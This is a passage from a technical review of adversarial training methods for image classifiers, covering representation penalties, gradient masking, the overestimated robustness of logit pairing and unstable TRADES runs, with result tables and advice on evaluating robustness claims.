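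Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, describe a measure that avoids choosing a particular perturbation. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the pixels. For a small step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction $v$,

$$\|z(x+\epsilon v)-z(x)\|_2^2\approx\epsilon^2\,v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v.$$

For small pixel changes, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $J^{\top}J$ gives the largest displacement of the representation per unit of change. Averaging $J^{\top}J$ over many images shows which changes a network generally amplifies. Two networks can arrange the same images similarly and still differ greatly in this matrix, so a high similarity score between their representations does not imply equal robustness. The linear approximation holds only for small perturbations, and 8/255 on every pixel may be too large.

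A direct test of the claim would be to train the same network with and without the pseudo-label penalty and apply the same attack to both versions. Each displacement in the internal representation could then be split into the part that changes the last layer's output and the part that does not. According to the algebra, the first part should shrink. If the second part also shrank, that would be the implicit suppression Li and colleagues describe.

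### Constraining the relations between images

Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, penalise the representation itself, but they compare images with each other instead of comparing each image with its own perturbed version. For a batch of $B$ images, their method, LFRC, computes the cosine similarity $M_{ij}$ between the clean representations of images $i$ and $j$, and $M'_{ij}$ between the perturbed ones. The loss is

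$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}e^{|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}|},\qquad\lambda=100.$$

The idea came from plots of these similarities for adversarially trained networks. With the images sorted by class, clean images formed bright blocks along the diagonal because images of the same class had similar representations. The blocks faded under attack. The four vehicle classes formed compact blocks of their own, while the six animal classes blurred into one large block.

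LFRC does not limit how far an attack moves the representations. Suppose the clean representations of a cat and a dog are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the attack swaps them. The similarity between the two images is 0 before and after, so the penalty is at its minimum although both predictions are wrong. More generally, rotating all perturbed representations together leaves every similarity unchanged. A constant representation also minimises the penalty, since all similarities are then 1. The cross-entropy on perturbed inputs rules out both solutions.

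In practice, training seems to avoid the swap even without that cross-entropy. When Liu and colleagues added LFRC to ordinary training, ResNet-18 reached 50.1% robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10, about the same as plain adversarial training (50.0%). They tested this version only with gradient attacks.

To see how latent change relates to errors, they also compared the mean absolute difference between the two similarity matrices with the number of additional mistakes under attack in each batch. The correlation was 0.491 for plain adversarial training, 0.428 for adversarial logit pairing and 0.366 for TRADES. Squaring these values shows that the two quantities share between 13% and 24% of their variation. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an image that changes class usually moves towards the images of its new class. The correlation was weakest for TRADES, but three networks are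 too few to attribute this to the output penalty.

The table shows what LFRC added to three methods on ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, in per cent.

| Base method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with LFRC | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with LFRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 83.30 / 46.77 | 82.44 / 47.55 | 57.05 / 22.39 | 55.71 / 23.65 |
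| TRADES | 81.86 / 48.30 | 82.43 / 49.39 | 54.02 / 23.10 | 55.85 / 24.55 |
| Logit pairing | 83.95 / 47.42 | 83.33 / 48.18 | 58.57 / 21.10 | 59.15 / 22.84 |

Adding LFRC raised robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 1.7 on CIFAR-100. TRADES and logit pairing already tie each perturbed output to its clean counterpart, yet LFRC helped them at least about as much as it helped plain adversarial training. This suggests that matching outputs does not by itself fix the relations between representations.

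The gains are small, however, and depend on where in the network the penalty is applied. On a wide network, LFRC raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 only from 51.60% to 51.75%. The penalty improved plain adversarial training when applied after the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to between 45.9% and 46.5% when applied after any of the first three. When applied after the second or third block, it also raised accuracy against 20-step PGD, a weaker attack, so testing with PGD alone would have been misleading.

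Replacing the exponential with the plain absolute difference removed the gain (46.63%, compared with 46.77% without LFRC). This is odd, because the two penalties have almost the same gradient when the differences are small. Either a few large differences account for most of the benefit, or the results vary between runs by nearly as much as the effect. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, which would settle this.

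### Moving the perturbation into a latent space

Latent-space virtual adversarial training sounds like a way to stabilise representations, but its latent space belongs to a different network. Osada and colleagues first train an image generator with an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. They then train the classifier as follows:

1. The encoder converts the clean image $x$ into its code.
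2. One step of power iteration finds a change $r$ to the code, of limited length, that moves the classifier's prediction as far as possible.
3. The decoder turns the changed code into a new image, $x'=\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+r)$.
4. The training loss adds $\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))$ to the usual cross-entropy on labelled images.

The penalty still compares two outputs, so it constrains the classifier's own representation no more than TRADES does. The altered images differ from those in ordinary virtual adversarial training, which adds a pattern of fixed length, often resembling noise, to the pixels. The decoder produces mostly realistic images, whose distance from the original varies widely.

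Osada and colleagues tried two generators. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into 128 numbers and loses detail. Glow, a normalising flow, is exactly invertible and keeps all 3,072 dimensions. The table gives test errors on clean images, without and with data augmentation, for models trained with 1,000 labelled images on SVHN and 4,000 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | SVHN | SVHN, augmented | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented |
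|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed pixels | 5.77% | 5.42% | 16.92% | 11.36% |
| Perturbed code, autoencoder | 4.44% | 4.20% | 13.90% | 14.64% |
| Perturbed code, Glow | 4.20% | 3.83% | 9.94% | 7.34% |

Glow gave the lowest error in every column. The autoencoder did worse than pixel perturbations on augmented CIFAR-10, which Osada and colleagues attribute to its blurry reconstructions. Even with no perturbation ($r=0$), the autoencoder returns a different image from its input, so the penalty partly measures the classifier's response to blur. This reconstruction error also breaks power iteration's assumption that the divergence and its gradient are zero at $r=0$. Glow satisfies the assumption because it reconstructs the image exactly.

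These numbers do not measure robustness. A small change to the latent code can alter many pixels by more than 8/255, and an attacker who perturbs pixels directly can produce images that the decoder rarely would. The experiment supports using latent perturbations to improve clean accuracy with few labels, but it does not show whether they help against PGD or AutoAttack.

### Letting representations change

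Wang and colleagues argue against keeping representations fixed, because robustness requires only that the clean and perturbed inputs have the same predicted class. In their view, adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean inputs because it forces different inputs into similar representations, which creates a mismatch between input space and latent space.

Their first evidence comes from an experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They call a training image a boundary sample if the network classifies it correctly but an attack with a perturbation limit of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, can change the prediction. They trained networks for 100 epochs, reducing the perturbation either for these images or for all the other correctly classified ones. For boundary samples, reducing the limit to 0.8/255 or to zero had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation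 improved clean accuracy. The same reductions for the other images severely damaged robustness.

Wang and colleagues infer that the network fails to turn the perturbations of boundary samples into useful changes in its representation, so these perturbations only complicate the decision boundary. A simpler explanation, which does not involve latent space, is that if an attack of 0.8/255 already fools the network on an image, the network will probably fail on it at 8/255 however it trains. Giving up on such images therefore loses little robustness. Weaker perturbations also conflict less with the clean image, which could explain the better clean accuracy. The experiment compares accuracies without measuring representations, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

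They define their alternative target, robust alignment, for every layer $h$ and every fraction $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

$$h(x+\mu\,\delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big).$$

The representation should move in a straight line and at an even pace as the perturbation grows. If an activation is 1.0 on the clean image and 0.2 under the full perturbation, it should be 0.6 halfway. The logits then also move in a straight line. If the clean and fully perturbed inputs have the same predicted class, so does every input between them, because a class that has the highest logit at both ends of a line has it everywhere along the line.

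The definition allows a very stable representation. If the representation does not move at all, both sides of the equation are zero, so even a constant representation satisfies it. The definition restricts how the representation moves but not how far, so it conflicts less with latent penalties than Wang and colleagues' argument suggests. Their view that predictions can agree while representations differ also follows from the 503 free directions.

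Nor does their training loss act on inner layers directly. It takes two augmented copies of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, attacks both, and mixes the perturbed copies with a random weight $s$. The penalty is

$$D\big(f(s\,x'_1+(1-s)\,x'_2),\;s\,f(x_1)+(1-s)\,f(x_2)\big),$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If the clean predictions are $(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $(0.7,\,0.3)$ and $s=0.5$, the target for the mixed image is $(0.8,\,0.2)$. Wang and colleagues draw $s$ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. In those cases the penalty nearly reduces to an ordinary comparison between the clean and perturbed predictions for one copy. They apply it only to images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

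They also prove that, as the perturbation limit approaches zero, the penalty depends on the second and higher derivatives of the prediction but not on the first. This fits the idea of allowing change as long as it is even, since a straight line has a slope but no curvature. In that limit, though, there is no attack left, so the theorem describes mixing two clean copies.

The full method, RAAT, combines this penalty with the smaller perturbation for boundary samples. The table compares RAAT with plain adversarial training, TRADES and Cons-AT, which penalises differences between the predictions for two augmented copies of an input after both are perturbed. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, as percentages averaged over three runs.

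| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 82.92 / 46.74 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 59.95 / 27.27 |
| TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 59.51 / 27.71 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 / 47.72 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 60.84 / 27.74 |
| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | 87.54 / 51.76 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 59.89 / 27.81 |

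RAAT improves on the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training by 0.5 to 1.2 points with no real loss of clean accuracy, which few methods in this field achieve. Its lead over Cons-AT is much smaller. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the lead is 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points in robust accuracy, about as large as the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, the wide network has higher clean accuracy when trained with Cons-AT than with RAAT. When Wang and colleagues added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training procedure that averages weights, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.09% to 82.76%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%.

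These results show that RAAT works somewhat better than its baselines, but they do not show that rigid representations cause the loss of clean accuracy. AR-AT ties the perturbed representation to the clean one, which Wang and colleagues advise against. It still beat TRADES on clean accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without losing robustness, so it is hard to argue that a latent penalty must reduce clean accuracy.

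## When the penalty hides weaknesses instead of removing them

A consistency penalty covers only the perturbed inputs that the training attack finds. A network can lower the penalty by making its predictions stable under every allowed perturbation, or by distorting its loss surface so that the attack no longer finds the harmful ones, which is called gradient masking. Both reduce the training loss and the error measured with the same attack.

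Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give this gap a name. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss at the worst allowed perturbations and $\hat L(\theta,A)$ the average loss at the perturbations that an attack $A$ finds. The network's obscurity to $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,A)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,A).$$

Adversarial training minimises $\hat L$, the adversarial risk estimated with a particular attack. It can do this by reducing the true risk or by increasing the obscurity, which is the gap between the true risk and the estimate. Stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of four out of five published defences to below 10%, and the exception was plain adversarial training.

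### How an attack gets stuck

Suppose a single number $s$ between $-8$ and $8$ describes the perturbation. The loss is 0.1 on the clean image, at $s=0$. To the left, it rises to 0.2 at $s=-1$ and falls after that, passing 0.1 again at $s=-2$. To the right, it dips slightly until $s=1$ and then climbs to 3 at $s=8$. PGD starts at 0 with steps of 2. The gradient points left, so PGD moves to $-2$, where the gradient points right and sends it back to 0. It alternates between these two points however many steps it takes, and never reaches a loss above 0.1.

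PGD reaches the loss of 3 from any random start between 1 and 8, which covers 7 out of 16 starts in this example. With 3,072 pixel values, such starts can be far rarer. If one start in a thousand succeeds, 100 restarts have about a 10% chance of finding the harmful perturbation, and 10,000 restarts almost certainly find it. TRADES starts its training attack almost exactly at the clean image, so a small bump around each image could be enough to trap the attack.

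Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this kind of distortion in an ImageNet network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on single-step attacks. On an ordinary network of the same design, the single-step attack reached 19% of the loss an iterative attack found, but on the adversarially trained one it reached only 7%. The trained network's loss surface had become so curved near each image that the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The surface had not flattened, since its average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's.

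Perturbations from an undefended network exposed the weakness. They made the adversarially trained network misclassify 36.3% of inputs, compared with 26.6% when the attack used that network's own gradients. Perturbations made with those gradients were also less effective against a different, undefended network, which misclassified 36.4% of them, compared with 43.8% of perturbed inputs from another undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

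### The rise and fall of adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing, which penalises the distance between clean and perturbed logits, had 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. Adversarial training without the pairing reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. The attacks had a perturbation limit of 16/255, took at most ten steps and were all targeted, meaning that each tried to produce one particular wrong class. They used targeted attacks because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed merely by confusing two similar breeds of dog.

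Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, then tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released, using targeted PGD for up to 1,000 steps at the same limit. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. Under an untargeted attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Even with the original evaluation code, increasing the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. In plots, the loss around test images was sometimes bumpier for the paired network than for an ordinary one. PGD needed more steps to succeed on the paired network, but at 16/255 the accuracy of both networks fell to almost zero.

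Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%. The released model, which Engstrom and colleagues tested, also differed from the version Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended. That version applies cross-entropy to both clean and perturbed inputs, while the tested model applied it to clean inputs only, according to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018).

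### Cheaper penalties and a small remaining gain

Mosbach and colleagues extended the tests to three datasets and to two cheaper penalties from the same paper, neither of which uses an attack during training. Clean logit pairing splits a batch of $m$ clean images into two halves and penalises the distance between the logits of randomly matched images. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits directly. With squared distances, the two penalties are

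$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_{i+m/2})\big\|_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

Both methods also add Gaussian noise to the training images. On handwritten digits, Kannan and colleagues measured 86.4% accuracy under PGD for logit squeezing and 93.2% for adversarial training, which takes many times as much computation. Training with noise alone gave about 25%.

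Mosbach and colleagues trained their own models because no official ones were available. On digits, logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy against 40 small PGD steps. Using 200 larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 random restarts reduced it to 5.0%. Accuracy with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 16/255, twice the usual limit. "Half adversarial" means training with cross-entropy on equal numbers of clean and perturbed inputs.

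| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary, adversarial pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial, adversarial pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
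| Fully adversarial, adversarial pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing looks like the most robust method in the table against the short attack, but it loses nearly all its accuracy against the long one. Adversarial logit pairing keeps 10.7% accuracy against the long attack, compared with 7.3% for half-adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so the standard error of this difference is about 1.3 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, pairing added nothing to fully adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gain is real robustness or a distortion that their strongest attack did not overcome.

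The gain also varied between datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, adding pairing to half-adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. With fully adversarial training, pairing raised accuracy under that attack only from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The accuracy of a second model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

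### Unstable runs of TRADES

Like TRADES, the version of logit pairing that reached 10.7% combines cross-entropy on clean inputs with a penalty for differences between clean and perturbed outputs. TRADES nevertheless remained a standard baseline. Li, Liang and colleagues examined whether TRADES has the same weakness in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 repeatedly with a penalty weight of 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the random seed. The table compares two of these runs.

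| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A researcher who relied on clean accuracy and PGD would choose the unstable network, although it is only about half as robust. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that searches without gradients, succeeds more often than PGD despite using less information about the network, so PGD must be missing perturbations that exist.

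Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy against PGD was at least eight points higher than against Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings, and the table gives the number that were unstable.

| Penalty weight | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
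| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small weights, small batches and high learning rates all make instability more likely. The usual weight of 6 is much safer but does not rule instability out. A zero in the table does not prove that a setting is safe, because even if a quarter of all runs at that setting were unstable, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

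The number of classes also affects stability. With batches of 256 and a weight of 1, only one of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. The earlier TRADES results on CIFAR-10 are therefore mostly reliable, particularly those that hold up under AutoAttack. But the original measurements at weights of 1 and below used only PGD, so some may be too high.

These experiments kept the learning rate constant, whereas most researchers reduce it during training. With a schedule that reduced it twice, all three runs at a weight of 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. All three runs at a weight of 3 were stable, as were those at 6.

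### Why the runs go wrong

To follow the problem during training, Li, Liang and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further an attack could still raise the loss according to the gradient. For a perturbed input $x'$ with loss gradient $g$,

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\epsilon\|g\|_1-(x'-x)^{\top}g.$$

With two pixels, a limit of 8 on the change to each, and a gradient of $(1,-1)$, the attack has converged if it has moved the pixels by $(8,-8)$, and FOSC is $16-16=0$. If it has moved them by $(8,3)$, FOSC is $16-5=11$, because the second pixel's change is still far from $-8$. A high FOSC at the end of an attack shows that PGD has not converged.

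In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. At the same time, the gap between accuracy on clean and perturbed training images shrank suddenly and sometimes became negative, and when it was negative, the attack was making images easier to classify.

Li, Liang and colleagues attribute this to the TRADES attack raising the divergence between two predictions while the weight update lowers the same divergence. They think this lets the network overfit to the attack. They found that the gradient of the KL penalty spiked when instability began, but the gradient of the clean cross-entropy did not. When they kept the TRADES loss but replaced its attack with ordinary PGD on the true label, instability almost disappeared. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.0%, the same as in regular runs, but clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%.

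The experiment is good evidence that the attack matters, but it does not explain why a smaller penalty weight makes masking more common. Perhaps a weak penalty does not outweigh the clean cross-entropy enough to flatten the loss surface, and a small distortion that misleads the attack is easier to learn. Adversarial weight perturbation should smooth the loss surface, but it did not help. All ten runs at a weight of 3 were unstable with it, compared with seven without it.

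Some runs recovered by themselves. In one case, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142, FOSC fell almost to zero, and the weight gradients shrank in the next epoch. Li, Liang and colleagues suspect that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the distorted region.

Their repair imitates this. After each epoch, the training program measures FOSC on validation images. If the value exceeds a threshold, it adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch and does not save the affected checkpoint as the best one. For the previously unstable seeds, the repair raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.2% to 52.9%. These results do not separate the effect of the noise from that of rejecting bad checkpoints, which alone might recover much of the accuracy.

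### Whether fixed pseudo-labels reduce the risk

Replacing the KL divergence in the training attack with the cross-entropy against a hard pseudo-label should help. Suppose the clean prediction is $(0.70,\,0.30)$ and a random start changes it to $(0.72,\,0.28)$. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the perturbed logits is $(0.02,\,-0.02)$, so an attack that increases the divergence raises the first logit further and makes the prediction more confident. With the first class as the hard pseudo-label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is $(-0.28,\,0.28)$, so the attack lowers the first logit, as it should.

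Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues describe this problem in their work on unlabelled images. Even for their method with online soft targets, they ran the attack using the most probable class as the label and used the KL divergence only in the training loss. In their experiments, this worked better than running the attack by maximising the divergence. The same problem may explain why perturbed images became easier to classify than clean ones in the unstable TRADES runs.

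They also found that a fixed target protects against a cruder failure. When they trained on unlabelled images with neither fixed pseudo-labels nor a stop-gradient on the target, the network learned to predict equal probabilities for every class, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance even without an attack. On labelled images, letting the gradient flow through the target did not cause this problem.

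A fixed target does not always prevent masking. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network trained on true labels, which do not change, and it still weakened the single-step attack. Adding a pseudo-label term to a TRADES base loss also leaves the KL attack in place. Soft targets can add further risks. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), label smoothing made networks trained on single-step attacks falsely appear robust to PGD, whereas PGD exposed the weakness in networks trained without smoothing.

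No published experiment appears to compare how often masking occurs with fixed pseudo-labels and with moving soft targets. Li, Wu and colleagues report that their pseudo-label penalty gives robustness to larger perturbations, but this would not show whether fixed pseudo-labels cause less masking, because a masked network can also keep its apparent accuracy at larger perturbation limits.

The nearest evidence comes from a model that Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues trained with both kinds of target. Its accuracy was 64.9% under a gradient-free attack and 61.1% under PGD, so it did not show the usual sign of masking. An attack that tried each wrong class separately reduced accuracy to 56.3%. On some of the images where only this attack succeeded, PGD's final loss varied between restarts. Masking therefore seems limited in this model, but one model is not enough to tell how often training leads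 to masking.

A proper test could start from the CIFAR-100 settings at which seven of ten TRADES runs were unstable. It would vary the attack and the target separately, with at least ten seeds for each combination, and compare results under PGD and Square Attack each time. If both changed at once, researchers could attribute an improvement to the pseudo-label when it came from the attack.

### Checks to demand of a robustness claim

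*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) lists three warning signs of masking from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues: attacks transferred from another model succeed more often than direct ones, single-step attacks work better than multi-step ones, and accuracy does not approach zero when the perturbation limit becomes very large. Any of these signs is reason to suspect masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out.

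Every evaluation should include a gradient-free attack. Some of these attacks compare the loss at points a finite distance apart, so a tiny bump around the image misleads them less. However, they cannot replace a well-tuned gradient attack. A single gradient-free run against logit squeezing on handwritten digits left 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with many restarts left 5.0%. But on the unstable TRADES network, the gradient-free Square Attack found far more errors than any of the gradient attacks.

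An evaluation with PGD needs many restarts and several step sizes, and it should show that adding more no longer changes the results. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports only a marginal drop in accuracy with 1,000 restarts, and similar results from gradient-based attacks and AutoAttack. *MemLoss* (2025) likewise reports that extra steps and restarts made little difference for a model trained with TRADES.

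Several seeds are necessary because masking can depend on chance. If one run in ten is unstable, there is a 73% chance that a set of three runs will include no unstable ones. Averaging across seeds can also hide the problem, so a paper should report PGD and AutoAttack results for each seed. Choosing the best seed or checkpoint by PGD accuracy is particularly risky because masking raises PGD accuracy.

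The attack must also suit the defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because researchers developed those attacks against earlier defences. The evaluator should ask why the defence might stop a known attack and change the attack accordingly. Sometimes a different loss is enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks trained on voting data were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and a modified loss made the attack work again.

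One obvious way to adapt an attack to a consistency penalty is to have it increase the quantity that training minimised. The adapted attack in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) increases the defence's whole training loss, which includes the squared distance between clean and perturbed predictions. It was significantly stronger than standard PGD but did not reduce accuracy below the AutoAttack result. Adapted attacks can be stronger than AutoAttack, though. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse defence with 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.25% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

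An evaluator of the pseudo-label penalty should try attacks that maximise the loss against the true label, the pseudo-label and the full clean prediction. It is also worth testing the defended network on perturbations generated from a network trained without the penalty, because the penalty cannot have weakened the gradients used to produce them.

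## Comparison with other adversarial training objectives

Plain adversarial training compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the true label, while TRADES compares it with the prediction on the clean input. Other objectives reweight the TRADES comparison, compare two perturbed views of one image, or act on the weights, the attack or the network's derivatives. Their published gains often come partly from differences in augmentation, network size and stopping time, as well as from the loss. Experiments that train networks in the same way with each objective remove most of these differences.

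### MART and misclassified images

MART, from 2020, keeps the TRADES penalty but varies its weight from image to image. In the notation used so far, its loss is

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-f_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the clean probability of the true class. The boosted cross-entropy, $\mathrm{BCE}(q,y)=-\log q_y-\log(1-\max_{k\ne y}q_k)$, also penalises the highest probability of any wrong class. The attack is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy.

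In the earlier TRADES example, the true class has a clean probability of 0.7 and the KL divergence is 0.208. With $\lambda=6$, the MART penalty is $6\times0.3\times0.208=0.375$. If the second class were the true one, the clean prediction would be wrong, the factor of 0.3 would become 0.8, and the penalty would be 1.001. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes MART as adding the boundary error only for misclassified images, but the loss changes the weight on this error gradually.

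MART penalises disagreement between the clean and perturbed predictions most heavily where the clean prediction is wrong. This can help because MART, unlike TRADES, also trains the model to predict the true label on the perturbed input. Once that prediction improves, the penalty can pull the clean prediction towards the right class.

MART looks best against PGD but loses its lead against other attacks. Wang and colleagues trained MART alongside the other objectives when they tested RAAT, and the table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The C&W attack increases the gap between logits instead of increasing the cross-entropy.

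| Training | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 50.34% | 48.51% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 51.88% | 49.33% | 47.62% |
| MART | 52.83% | 48.66% | 46.70% |

MART's accuracy falls by 4.2 points when the attack changes from PGD to C&W, compared with 1.8 for plain adversarial training and 2.6 for TRADES. Much of MART's advantage is therefore specific to attacks on the cross-entropy. MART also has the lowest clean accuracy of the three, at 77.93%, compared with 82.92% for plain adversarial training.

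### Comparing two perturbed views

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the method that appeared as Cons-AT in the comparison with RAAT. With $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ for two separately attacked copies of an image, and plain adversarial training as the base, its loss is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'_i),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f^{\tau}(x'_1)\,\|\,f^{\tau}(x'_2)\big).$$

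JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and $f^{\tau}$ is the prediction after dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$. Tack and colleagues set $\tau=0.5$ to sharpen the predictions, because robust networks tend to make low-confidence predictions. For example, this changes $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ to about $(0.78,\,0.20,\,0.02)$.

They reason that the direction of a successful attack carries information about the image. In 77.45% of successful attacks, the network predicted the wrong class with the highest probability on the clean image. If attacks change the prediction for one crop of a dog image to "cat" and for another to "horse", the penalty pulls the two predictions together.

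An ablation compares this penalty with more familiar forms of consistency. All four versions use PreAct-ResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with the same augmentations.

| Views in the penalty | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.41% | 55.18% |
| Two clean views | 88.01% | 53.11% |
| One clean, one perturbed | – | 53.20% |
| Two perturbed views | 86.45% | 56.38% |

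Consistency regularisation between clean views raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.1, whereas regularisation between attacked views raised both. The clean-view penalty is computed without an attack, so training can reduce it without making the network more robust.

In the third row, which is the closest to the subject of this report, tying a clean view to a perturbed one lowered the score by 2.0 points. This result does not carry over directly to TRADES, because the two views here come from different augmentations, the divergence is different, and the label loss acts on perturbed inputs. Tack and colleagues give only a PGD result for this version, so its ranking under AutoAttack is unknown.

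### How much the augmentation contributes

Most of the improvement in the paper comes from stronger augmentation. Tack and colleagues combine Cutout, which blanks out a square patch, with AutoAugment, a set of image changes that an automatic search selected for ordinary training. With crops and flips alone, final accuracy against 100-step PGD was 44.86%. Adding Cutout raised it to 49.95%, then AutoAugment raised it to 55.18% and the consistency penalty to 56.38%. The penalty accounts for 1.2 of the 11.5 percentage points gained.

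The main results compare the full method with baselines that use only crops and flips, so they measure the combined effect of both changes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against ten-step PGD.

| Base method and network | Best, alone | Best, with Tack | Final, alone | Final, with Tack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 47.63% | 49.05% | 40.43% | 48.57% |
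| TRADES, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 49.32% | 49.01% | 46.32% | 47.68% |
| MART, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 46.74% | 48.95% | 43.46% | 48.91% |
| Plain, wide | 51.24% | 54.08% | 45.62% | 52.36% |
| TRADES, wide | 53.02% | 53.11% | 46.17% | 51.94% |
| MART, wide | 50.62% | 53.33% | 44.96% | 52.41% |

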